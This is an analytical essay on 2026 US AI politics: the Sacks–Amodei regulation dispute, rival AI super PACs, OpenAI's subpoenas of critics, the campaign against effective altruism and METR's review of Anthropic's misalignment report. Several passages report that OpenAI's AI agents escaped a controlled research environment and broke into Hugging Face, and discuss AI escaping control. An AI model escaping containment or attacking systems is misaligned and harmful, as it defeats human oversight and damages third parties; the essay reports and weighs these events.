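In June 2026 the administration went further and temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). A month later some of OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Officials worried about cyberattacks and researchers worried about losing control of AI could now cite the same example. By August, *Which AI camp has Trump’s ear now?* in The Business Times described a contest between accelerationists, who wanted light regulation, and people with security concerns. The policy had changed, but a temporary limit on foreign customers fell far short of the compulsory safety plans and audits in SB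 1047.

Sacks continued to argue for the accelerationists after his term as adviser ended in March. In August the investor Gavin Baker, speaking on a podcast that Sacks co-hosted, accused Amodei of turning the public against AI, and Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Amodei answered on X that the effect of regulation depended on its content, and that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the leading labs and helped smaller competitors. He attributed the public's hostility to AI to a lack of trust, denied that warnings from people like him were the main cause, and admitted that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised. Sacks replied that a federal AI agency would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and that models would wait for approval while China raced ahead.

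Kahn sided mostly with Amodei, noting that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. He added that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The China example only partly answers Sacks, who was worried about delays before a model's release, which labelling rules don't cause. The restaurant comparison is also incomplete, because health inspectors know what a dirty kitchen looks like, but nobody yet has a test that can reliably show an advanced AI model is safe. An agency might therefore keep a model waiting for months and still not know whether to approve it.

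## Campaign money and accusations of hidden sponsorship, 2025 to 2026

While Sacks and Amodei argued about regulation, people on both sides were spending money to influence who would be elected to vote on it. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new $100 million super PAC network called Leading the Future. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would take a position much like Sacks's, support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it blamed for holding AI back. A rival network called Public First, whose largest known donor is Anthropic, supports candidates who want stricter rules.

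### Two networks

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome rules, and spreading money among possible allies in both parties. A central super PAC collects the money, Think Big spends it on Democrats, and American Mission spends it on Republicans.

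The network's announced totals were much higher than its filings. It said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but NOTUS found $50.3 million in the main committee's filing with the Federal Election Commission. Unpaid pledges might explain the gap, as might gifts to the network's nonprofit arm, which doesn't have to name its donors. By 31 March 2026 the main committee had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Four people gave $75 million of that: Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, but the tracker links to the filings, so anyone can check it.)

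Public First, by contrast, centres on a nonprofit, Public First Action, with three super PACs tied to it. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported in September that the nonprofit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. One of the super PACs raised another $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

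The spending and results in the table come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. Public First's total is its own count.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
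| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $13–15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

The side that wanted more regulation therefore probably spent slightly more, though neither side spent much by the standards of that election, in which Fairshake spent $166 million and Musk more than $445 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes Anthropic and Andreessen as part of the same problem, in which a handful of AI donors had given over $180 million in total and were drowning out ordinary voters.

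### How the donors stay hidden

A super PAC has to name its donors, but a 501(c)(4) nonprofit generally doesn't. The nonprofit can buy issue advertisements itself or give money to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as the donor. Someone who looks up the super PAC's donors usually can't find out who funded the nonprofit.

Both networks use this arrangement. Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, runs advertisements promoting the industry's agenda in Congress and the states. Public First relies on the arrangement more for its election spending, because most of its money starts in the nonprofit. Anthropic's half is public knowledge, but the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) found that millions more came from donors whose names are not public. Accelerationists who complain about hidden money on the AI safety side are right about this, and most of what Leading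 the Future spends on candidates is easier to trace.

Many of the advertisements also conceal their purpose by not mentioning AI. One from the Anthropic-backed side praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* and found one network running opposite messages. Think Big told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while an advertisement in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior".

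### The Bores race

Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman and former computer engineer, sponsored the RAISE Act. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its first major target. Bores warned that the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI, according to Newsday. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him according to Bloomberg, or roughly $13 million according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman and the retiring congressman's chosen successor.

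Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but its spending doesn't explain that result well, because Bores's allies outspent it by more than half. Lasher also had the incumbent's support, so a vote for him wasn't necessarily a vote against regulating AI. Carrick Flynn had lost in Oregon four years earlier despite $10 million in support from Bankman-Fried. These are only two races, but they suggest that a rich outside supporter can't easily decide a crowded Democratic primary by spending money.

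Leading the Future also lost some of its donors because of the victory. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't donate again.

### The midterms

By November the two networks had mostly stopped fighting. According to an Intercept analysis reported by HR NEWS, they had put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

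Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and had hardly any record on AI. It did badly in closer races. It and an allied super PAC spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Republicans that Leading the Future supported in Montana and North Carolina also lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

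Public First won fewer races, but some of its winners matter more to AI policy. They include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. A network largely funded by an AI safety company helped elect someone known for legislating on bias, which counts against the claim that safety money always works against the left's priorities. Public First also supported Valerie Foushee, whose office had published the House Science Committee's criticism of AI safety research in 2023.

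Winning candidates don't always do what their supporters want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. McAdams, another of its main beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails". But the network doesn't need a majority, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and a few dozen friendly legislators can be enough to block or weaken one.

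Voters' views on AI are much less clear from the results. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. But HR NEWS reports that voters didn't rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Both can be true, because people often say an issue mattered when asked about it, even if they wouldn't have mentioned it themselves.

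Candidates' party explains many of the results at least as well as AI. Democrats did well across the country, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, present this partly as a rejection of Silicon Valley's donors. But Leading the Future's best-known losers were Republicans, while Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat it backed, kept his seat. The Democrats backed by Public First also did better than its Republicans. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI, one network's candidates should have done well and the other's badly in both parties.

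Primaries remove the effect of party, but voters can't endorse a position on AI that the advertisements never mention. Local votes on data centres are better evidence because each covers a single issue, and dozens of communities voted for restrictions. But those votes were largely about electricity bills, water and noise, so they don't show that voters fear extinction from AI or want SB 1047. A survey experiment could better measure how much a candidate's position on AI matters to voters by asking people to choose between two imaginary candidates who differ only on AI.

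### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI suspected that rivals were secretly paying some of the nonprofits that criticised it. Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit structure, and the company used that case to demand documents from its critics. In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, Field (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas by October 2025, including the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and the Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee.

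Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation and that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk. The brief made it reasonable to ask whether Musk was paying Encode. But OpenAI also asked for Encode's documents and communications about SB 53, which it didn't need to identify Encode's donors. It asked the Midas Project for all its funding sources, with dates and amounts, and for everything it had on OpenAI's governance.

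The evidence for hidden sponsorship was thin. Encode denied that Musk funded it, and the Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. The Future of Life Institute had received $10 million from Musk, but that gift had been public for a decade. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* describes another supposed link, a nonprofit chair who lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The company's elderly owners had named it after the street, which used to be called that.

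Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that in August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI's further inquiries into Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the company and Meta's possible role in it. OpenAI later won at trial, but that doesn't show that Musk controlled its other critics.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate them. Nobody has proved that this was the motive, though the breadth of the demands makes it plausible. Whatever the motive, the demands did harm, since insurers refused to cover the Midas Project. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reported that even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

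### Journalists on safety money

When NBC News covered the subpoenas that autumn, OpenAI complained about the reporter's funding. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism had placed the reporter at NBC on a fellowship, and the Future of Life Institute, which appeared in the story, was one of Tarbell's funders. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that NBC quietly added a disclosure. The complaint was fair because NBC should have told readers about the connection from the start, but the connection didn't make the story wrong.

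More broadly, critics allege that effective altruists are buying coverage that makes people afraid of AI. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* names Open Philanthropy as Tarbell's largest donor and reports that its fellowship grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, with safety and regulation among their most frequent subjects. Its examples also include stories about deepfakes, cheating, bigoted models and the energy that data centres use, which suggests that the funding did not replace coverage of present harms with stories about extinction.

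Tarbell says it never directs coverage, and people at several host newsrooms told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows. Neither article shows a funder ordering, changing or stopping a story. That doesn't rule out influence, because Tarbell chooses the fellows, and a newsroom that gets a free AI reporter will probably publish more about AI. It would be useful to compare the fellows' stories with those of other AI reporters at the same outlets.

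OpenAI supports newsrooms too, and has announced a programme giving five American news organisations grants and credits to experiment with AI (OpenAI, 2024). The money is not for covering AI, but the editors who accept it still have to report on the company.

### Who started Humans First

The suspicion of hidden origins is better founded for Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns against AI companies. In January 2026 two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated what became Humans First, and the centre gave it a loan. The group began as nonpartisan, with left and right wings, but relaunched in April as a conservative organisation under Amy Kremer, a Trump supporter who had helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

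Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls this a fake grassroots movement, designed to win conservative support for rules that effective altruists would control. Dossier's publisher, Jordan Schachtel, also advises Innovation Council Action, a pro-industry group with links to Sacks. He made this argument months before wider claims of a coordinated campaign spread in September 2026.

Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz and had separated from the Center for AI Safety before she joined (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). Her claim about the separation is hard to reconcile with Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, which reports that the centre's staff had asked who should lead the conservative wing and that a fellow activist recommended her. That summer Humans First still hadn't repaid the loan,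 and Kremer wouldn't say how large it was. Open Philanthropy had given the centre more than $10.5 million by early 2024, so effective altruist money probably helped to start Humans First, at least indirectly.

The record doesn't show that effective altruists control Humans First now. An unpaid loan gives the lender some leverage, and in May the group asked Trump to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release, which many AI safety advocates also want. But it has since concentrated on data centres, which anger people who have never heard of effective altruism. At a protest in New Jersey, Transformer found genuine local opponents who had already been fighting a data centre and knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

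### Paid support for the industry

Pro-industry groups have also paid for the appearance of public support. Build American AI boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used Google and Meta advertising records to estimate that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 to recruit them, or about a dollar each. The advertisements asked people to help America "beat China", so a signature is weak evidence that someone opposes AI regulation. The group didn't answer Transformer's questions about the campaign.

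In California, some child-safety advocates were dismayed to learn that OpenAI was funding the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. The funding was partly public. In January 2026, OpenAI had announced a partnership with the advocacy group Common Sense Media on a ballot measure about children and AI. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form it filed with the state that month, lists the coalition as "sponsored by OpenAI". But people shouldn't need to search official filings to find out who is behind a coalition they work with. Ann O'Leary, the OpenAI lawyer who signed the form, had accused the company's critics of dodging questions about "who is really funding them".

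The largest of these disputes concerns alleged payments to influencers. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, identified more than 80 people on X who had probably taken money to share articles about AI. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers", and others defended selling Nvidia's chips to China. The links went through a tracking address that the marketing firm Urban Legend appears to use to pay influencers per click. Most of the posts weren't labeled as advertisements. One of the labeled posts named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted Schachtel's articles.

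This is good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but it doesn't show who paid for most of them. Urban Legend declined to comment, and the investigation found no conclusive link to Nvidia (Radauskas, 2026, *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*). Several campaigns called OpenAI "woke", which Brockman is unlikely to have wanted, so there were probably several clients. The Midas Project, which ran the investigation, has its own quarrel with OpenAI, but it published its data, so others can check the links.

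## The campaign against effective altruism, September to December 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. A week later, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published the statement Pacing the Frontier (2026). They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" this work.

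The employees wanted the ability to slow AI down later if necessary, not an immediate slowdown. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's superintelligence lab. The signatories said they needed the government's help because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, openly supported the statement. Both nonprofits later featured in accusations of a plot.

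### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there for less than two months, after a longer period at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself, and that the people building it "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The thread has had more than 170 million views.

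In a Wall Street Journal profile, republished by Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower" and says he was only repeating in public what researchers discuss in private. He revealed no secret document or hidden accident. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same evening that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger's personal estimate of the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was more than 10%.

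Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. On 12 September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with a three-step plan. Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm* summarises the plan. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and checks on progress, and governments would try to coordinate. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace.

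### The administration responds

Trump first blamed "negative forces" for the warnings when he spoke to reporters in Ireland on 13 September. In a series of posts the next day, he called fears of AI a hoax, grouping them with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how Trump then phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

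Trump also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, but the posts quoted in Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'* don't mention effective altruism. By 15 September the Pentagon had named it, posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X over a picture of Trump saluting. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Hegseth had already attacked Anthropic in these terms in February, during the dispute over its contract.

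The same week, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data and defence company Palantir, published an essay against effective altruism in The Free Press. On 24 September, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, revealed a memo circulating in the White House. It accused effective altruists of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". Its author was a Trump political adviser who didn't work in the White House, though newspapers often call it a White House memo.

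The memo describes Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, as builders of the movement. Both have said they aren't effective altruists, but they are connected to the movement through Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, who now works at Anthropic. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026), published six weeks before Anthropic went public, reported that Senator Bernie Moreno had joined the criticism on 5 October, calling Dario Amodei's comments "panic-inducing" and his approach alarmist.

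### Who should decide

Sankar's argument, which The Free Press Journal summarises, is mainly about democracy:

1. AI will affect everyone, so ordinary Americans should have control over it.
2. The AI safety movement gets its ideas from effective altruism, a small group with unusual beliefs.
3. Its members are trying to take control of AI for themselves, under cover of protecting humanity.
4. Americans should therefore reject their warnings as well as their proposals.

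Sankar cites Bankman-Fried as a parallel, since he promised to give away a fortune to protect humanity and turned out to have stolen it. Sankar also compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism on X, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026).

The first two steps are close to what Cremer and Kemp wrote in 2021 and are largely right about the field's donors. The third fits the proposals badly. The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to act, whose leaders, unlike Anthropic's and Palantir's, answer to voters. Amodei's plan would give outsiders more access to his company. The fourth step doesn't follow, because a group can want too much power and still be right that a machine is dangerous.

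Some critics also contradict one another about motive. Sacks has long argued that Anthropic wants regulation because it would profit. Trump asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies, which is a good objection to Sacks's theory.

### The race with China

Trump's other argument was that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On this view, if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the United States loses its lead, so only China benefits from the panic. RedState's *Trump* (2026) goes further and asks whether AI's critics are serving Chinese propaganda, but offers no evidence that they are.

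This is a serious objection to slowing down alone. It is weaker against *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for an international effort for this reason, and against Amodei's essay, which said that some measures would need the cooperation of authoritarian governments. But China would have to agree, and according to the Wall Street Journal profile of Coxon, China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering". That makes it harder to believe that China was behind the warnings, but it also makes an agreement look unlikely, which helps Trump's case.

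The slogan assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. If Hubinger is right that nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence, the winner of the race might not control what it builds. The argument about China is therefore partly about how likely AI is to escape control, the question that already divided Andreessen from the AI safety camp in 2023.

### Shrimp, families and God

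The memo's line about shrimp summarises a moral objection that other critics have made at greater length. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* complains that the movement subordinates ordinary duties to family, God, country and truth to "utility". A conservative data analyst who writes as DataRepublican uses shrimp to show where this could lead. People farm and kill between 400 billion and a trillion shrimp a year. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, has published "moral weights" under which, by DataRepublican's reading, 32 shrimp count for as much as one human. At that rate, even 400 billion shrimp would count for as much as 12.5 billion people, more than the Earth's population.

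DataRepublican acknowledges that Rethink Priorities doesn't present its weights as absolute ratios of worth. The objection still has force, because most people think they owe more to their children than to strangers, and a method that adds up welfare impartially has trouble explaining why. The Economist, in an article the Hindustan Times republished as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, defends much of the movement but agrees that its calculations downplay duties such as keeping promises and looking after one's family. Torres made the same complaint about "hypothetical people" from the left in 2021.

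None of this bears on whether AI is dangerous, and people who care only about their own families can fear it too.

DataRepublican tries to connect the two. In the essay, DataRepublican claims that effective altruists need only show that the chance of extinction isn't zero, because any chance multiplied by an infinite loss outweighs everything else. DataRepublican objects that nobody can meaningfully calculate the future, and cites Hayek on planners who overestimate their own knowledge. Some people at the 2015 conference at Google reasoned from minuscule chances, but Hubinger's estimate is above 10%, and people can dispute that figure without any philosophy of infinite losses.

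The essay also contains a good argument for the other side. DataRepublican thinks many conservatives would refuse to allow virus research with a 1% risk of a leak that kills ten million people, even if it might well prevent the next swine flu. That is an expected loss of 100,000 lives. A one in 80,000 chance of AI killing everyone alive, about eight billion people, would carry the same expected loss. Anyone who would stop the virus research for that reason should at least want to know whether the risk from AI is lower than one in 80,000.

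### Singer and the Centre for Effective Altruism reply

The memo calls Peter Singer the movement's philosophical reference point. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer answers that this exaggerates his importance and that the memo brings up his most controversial opinions without showing that they influenced the movement. He would rather people judged the movement by its results. GiveWell estimates that the $2.6 billion it has directed to charities will save more than 340,000 lives. Singer says he has never been an AI doomer and has often complained that some effective altruists pay too much attention to extinction. But he thinks that AI could do enormous damage without killing everyone and that controlling it is no longer a long-term issue.

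Singer also cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, in which 61% would have put the movement's resources into relieving the present suffering of people and animals, while 35% preferred long-term causes, which then included AI safety. The figures are evidence against the charge that the movement neglects the living, but they are less useful against the criticism about shrimp, because the 61% includes people who would have spent the money on animals. Singer also admits that concern about AI has grown a great deal since the survey.

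Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, was milder. He told AFP that the movement could explain itself better and that its ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" (AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026)). He also said it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, because global health had received much more money for many years. Global health did receive more in the past, but AI safety now receives about half of Coefficient's giving.

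### Checking the evidence of coordination

Activists made the first accusations of a plot within a day of Coxon's thread. By 10 September Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) had collected several, including a claim that his resignation was the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the wider alarm was a "psyop" timed for the elections.

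The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, later made the fullest case. It alleges that effective altruists used the break-in at Hugging Face, the staff letter and Coxon's resignation in a premeditated effort to win public support for a slowdown. The Review misdescribes the letter as a call for the government to slow AI down, and several other steps in its argument are also weaker than they first appear.

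| What the Review reports | The difficulty |
|---|---|
| Two members of Congress who had received donations from Anthropic introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure | One bill was an amended version of an existing one, and the sponsor of the other openly cited the break-in |
| Page Hedley of Guidelight was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund | Hedley worked there in 2024 and 2025, and the Future Fund had collapsed in 2022 |
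| Steven Adler, also of Guidelight, worked at the Roots of Progress Institute | That institute promotes technological progress, so working there is poor evidence of wanting to slow AI |
| Researchers with effective altruist ties wrote a 91-page report on the break-in | OpenAI itself had disclosed the break-in five weeks earlier |
| Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon's thread | Anthropic had asked for a way to coordinate a pause in June, before OpenAI's disclosure |

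The last date comes from Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The evidence about Coxon himself is better. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him about 18 minutes before he posted his thread, so he must have spoken to the paper beforehand. Although his account was less than a week old and had no followers, three well-known AI safety advocates, including Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, reposted the thread within 15 minutes. An employee of Coefficient Giving did so after about 27 minutes.

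Pirate Wires then reported that a communications firm called DEY. had been arranging Coxon's interviews. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All' Worked With PR Firm*, the report relied on two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. A summary reposted by SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, adds that DEY. had booked interviews for Nate Soares, another prominent AI safety figure, that overlapped with Coxon's announcement, though this comes from a single unnamed source.

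When Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties, Coxon had answered, "Not at all." If Pirate Wires is right, that was false or at best very misleading. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. His account to the Journal and Pirate Wires's report could both be true if he made up his own mind and then got professional help with publicity. But he should have told Fox about any such help, because viewers had good reason to want to know.

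This falls far short of showing a plot by effective altruists. DEY.'s clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky, but also Timnit Gebru, who regards the movement as dangerous. Townhall found that Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022. The scholarship may help explain how he came to worry about AI, but hardly why he would leave a job at Anthropic ten weeks before the company listed on the stock market.

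Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, which defends Sacks, adds that the fund of Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025 and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, whose head was another of the first three to repost. The article admits that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. Its narrower claim, that Coxon's message spread through an existing network of advocates, is well supported. But the network doesn't explain the size of the reaction. Researchers had issued dire warnings for years, with many of the same advocates around to repeat them, and none had alarmed so many people so quickly. The Hugging Face break-in is a more obvious reason people were ready to listen this time.

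DataRepublican's evidence is thinner. In the essay, DataRepublican credits another writer, Kevin Bass, with tracing the money to nonprofits such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. DataRepublican also reports that others who traced the money kept finding effective altruism, and promises a map of the whole network the next day. Such a map can show that organisations share donors and former staff, which their own websites often disclose, but not that anyone gave an instruction. The person drawing it also chooses where to start.

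Someone could draw a similar network around the critics just as easily. Peter Thiel co-founded both The Stanford Review and Palantir, Sankar's employer, and Sacks once edited the Review. Trump phoned in to a conference run by Sacks's podcast, and within a day the Pentagon attacked effective altruism by name. Thiel was also the best-known early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, so by this method the Review belongs to the network it is exposing. Messages, shared drafts or payments for particular posts would be much better evidence of coordination on either side. So far the clearest example is the paid campaign against "AI doomers" that the Midas Project uncovered in November.

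### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Although Trump had called the danger a hoax, by the end of September he had asked the leading AI companies to join a voluntary safety pact and to undertake "tremendous self-policing". He also created a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Emil Michael, who had called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian. The White House says Trump has also asked his science and technology advisers for a report on AI's risks.

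The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor whether companies kept to the pact. Some evidence suggests that a company can police itself. According to The Economist, OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model on 28 September because it appeared too dangerous in testing. But without monitoring, the pact would do least to restrain the companies most likely to break it.

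The government's own testers are poorly placed to check. The former AI Safety Institute has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its findings, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Coefficient is giving one nonprofit, Redwood Research, more than three times the center's annual budget. If officials don't want groups with effective altruist donors to examine AI models, they will have to pay someone else to do it.

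The new arrangement also puts security officials in charge of AI safety. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, argued that treating AI safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. In that respect the accord does little for critics on the left, even though it came out of an attack on effective altruism, which they also oppose.

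### Is METR independent?

Amodei's plan depends on outside evaluators, and METR is one of the best known. Sacks says METR isn't independent, and one proposed remedy is to replace such nonprofits with commercial auditing firms.

There are real grounds for suspecting that METR would favour Anthropic, if it favoured any company. According to The Stanford Review, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, started an effective altruism society as a student and built METR inside an organisation run by Paul Christiano, who had once lived and worked with Amodei. Christiano is also a former trustee of Anthropic's trust. His wife, Ajeya Cotra, co-wrote the report on the Hugging Face break-in and used to work at Coefficient.

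On 20 October, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. It also wrote that examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than outsiders would think.

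An evaluator that took orders from Anthropic is unlikely to have published that a month before the company's stock market listing. Sacks could answer that this misses his point, because METR might be independent of Anthropic and still share its own donors' fear of AI, and such a group would be expected to write a gloomy review. The finding that the risk was low counts only slightly against this, because METR's reason implies that the risk will rise as models improve. The review is therefore good evidence that METR doesn't protect Anthropic, but it tells us little about whether METR exaggerates danger.

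Auditing firms would bring different problems. A company usually pays its own auditor, and Arthur Andersen was earning large consulting fees from Enron while it approved Enron's misleading accounts. Accountants also have agreed standards for a correct balance sheet, whereas the Associated Press reports that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents behave in the real world. Nonprofits and auditing firms both depend on AI companies for access, which the companies can limit or withdraw. A legal right of access would do more for evaluators' independence than replacing nonprofits with auditing firms. The government could then have a nonprofit and an auditing firm test the same model and compare their conclusions.

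### What Americans thought

Singer cites an Ipsos poll published in March, six months before the campaign, in which 66% of American adults agreed that AI development should slow down. In a September Politico poll, 63% said there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, presents the Politico result as a sign that hostility to AI grew after officials began attacking effective altruism.

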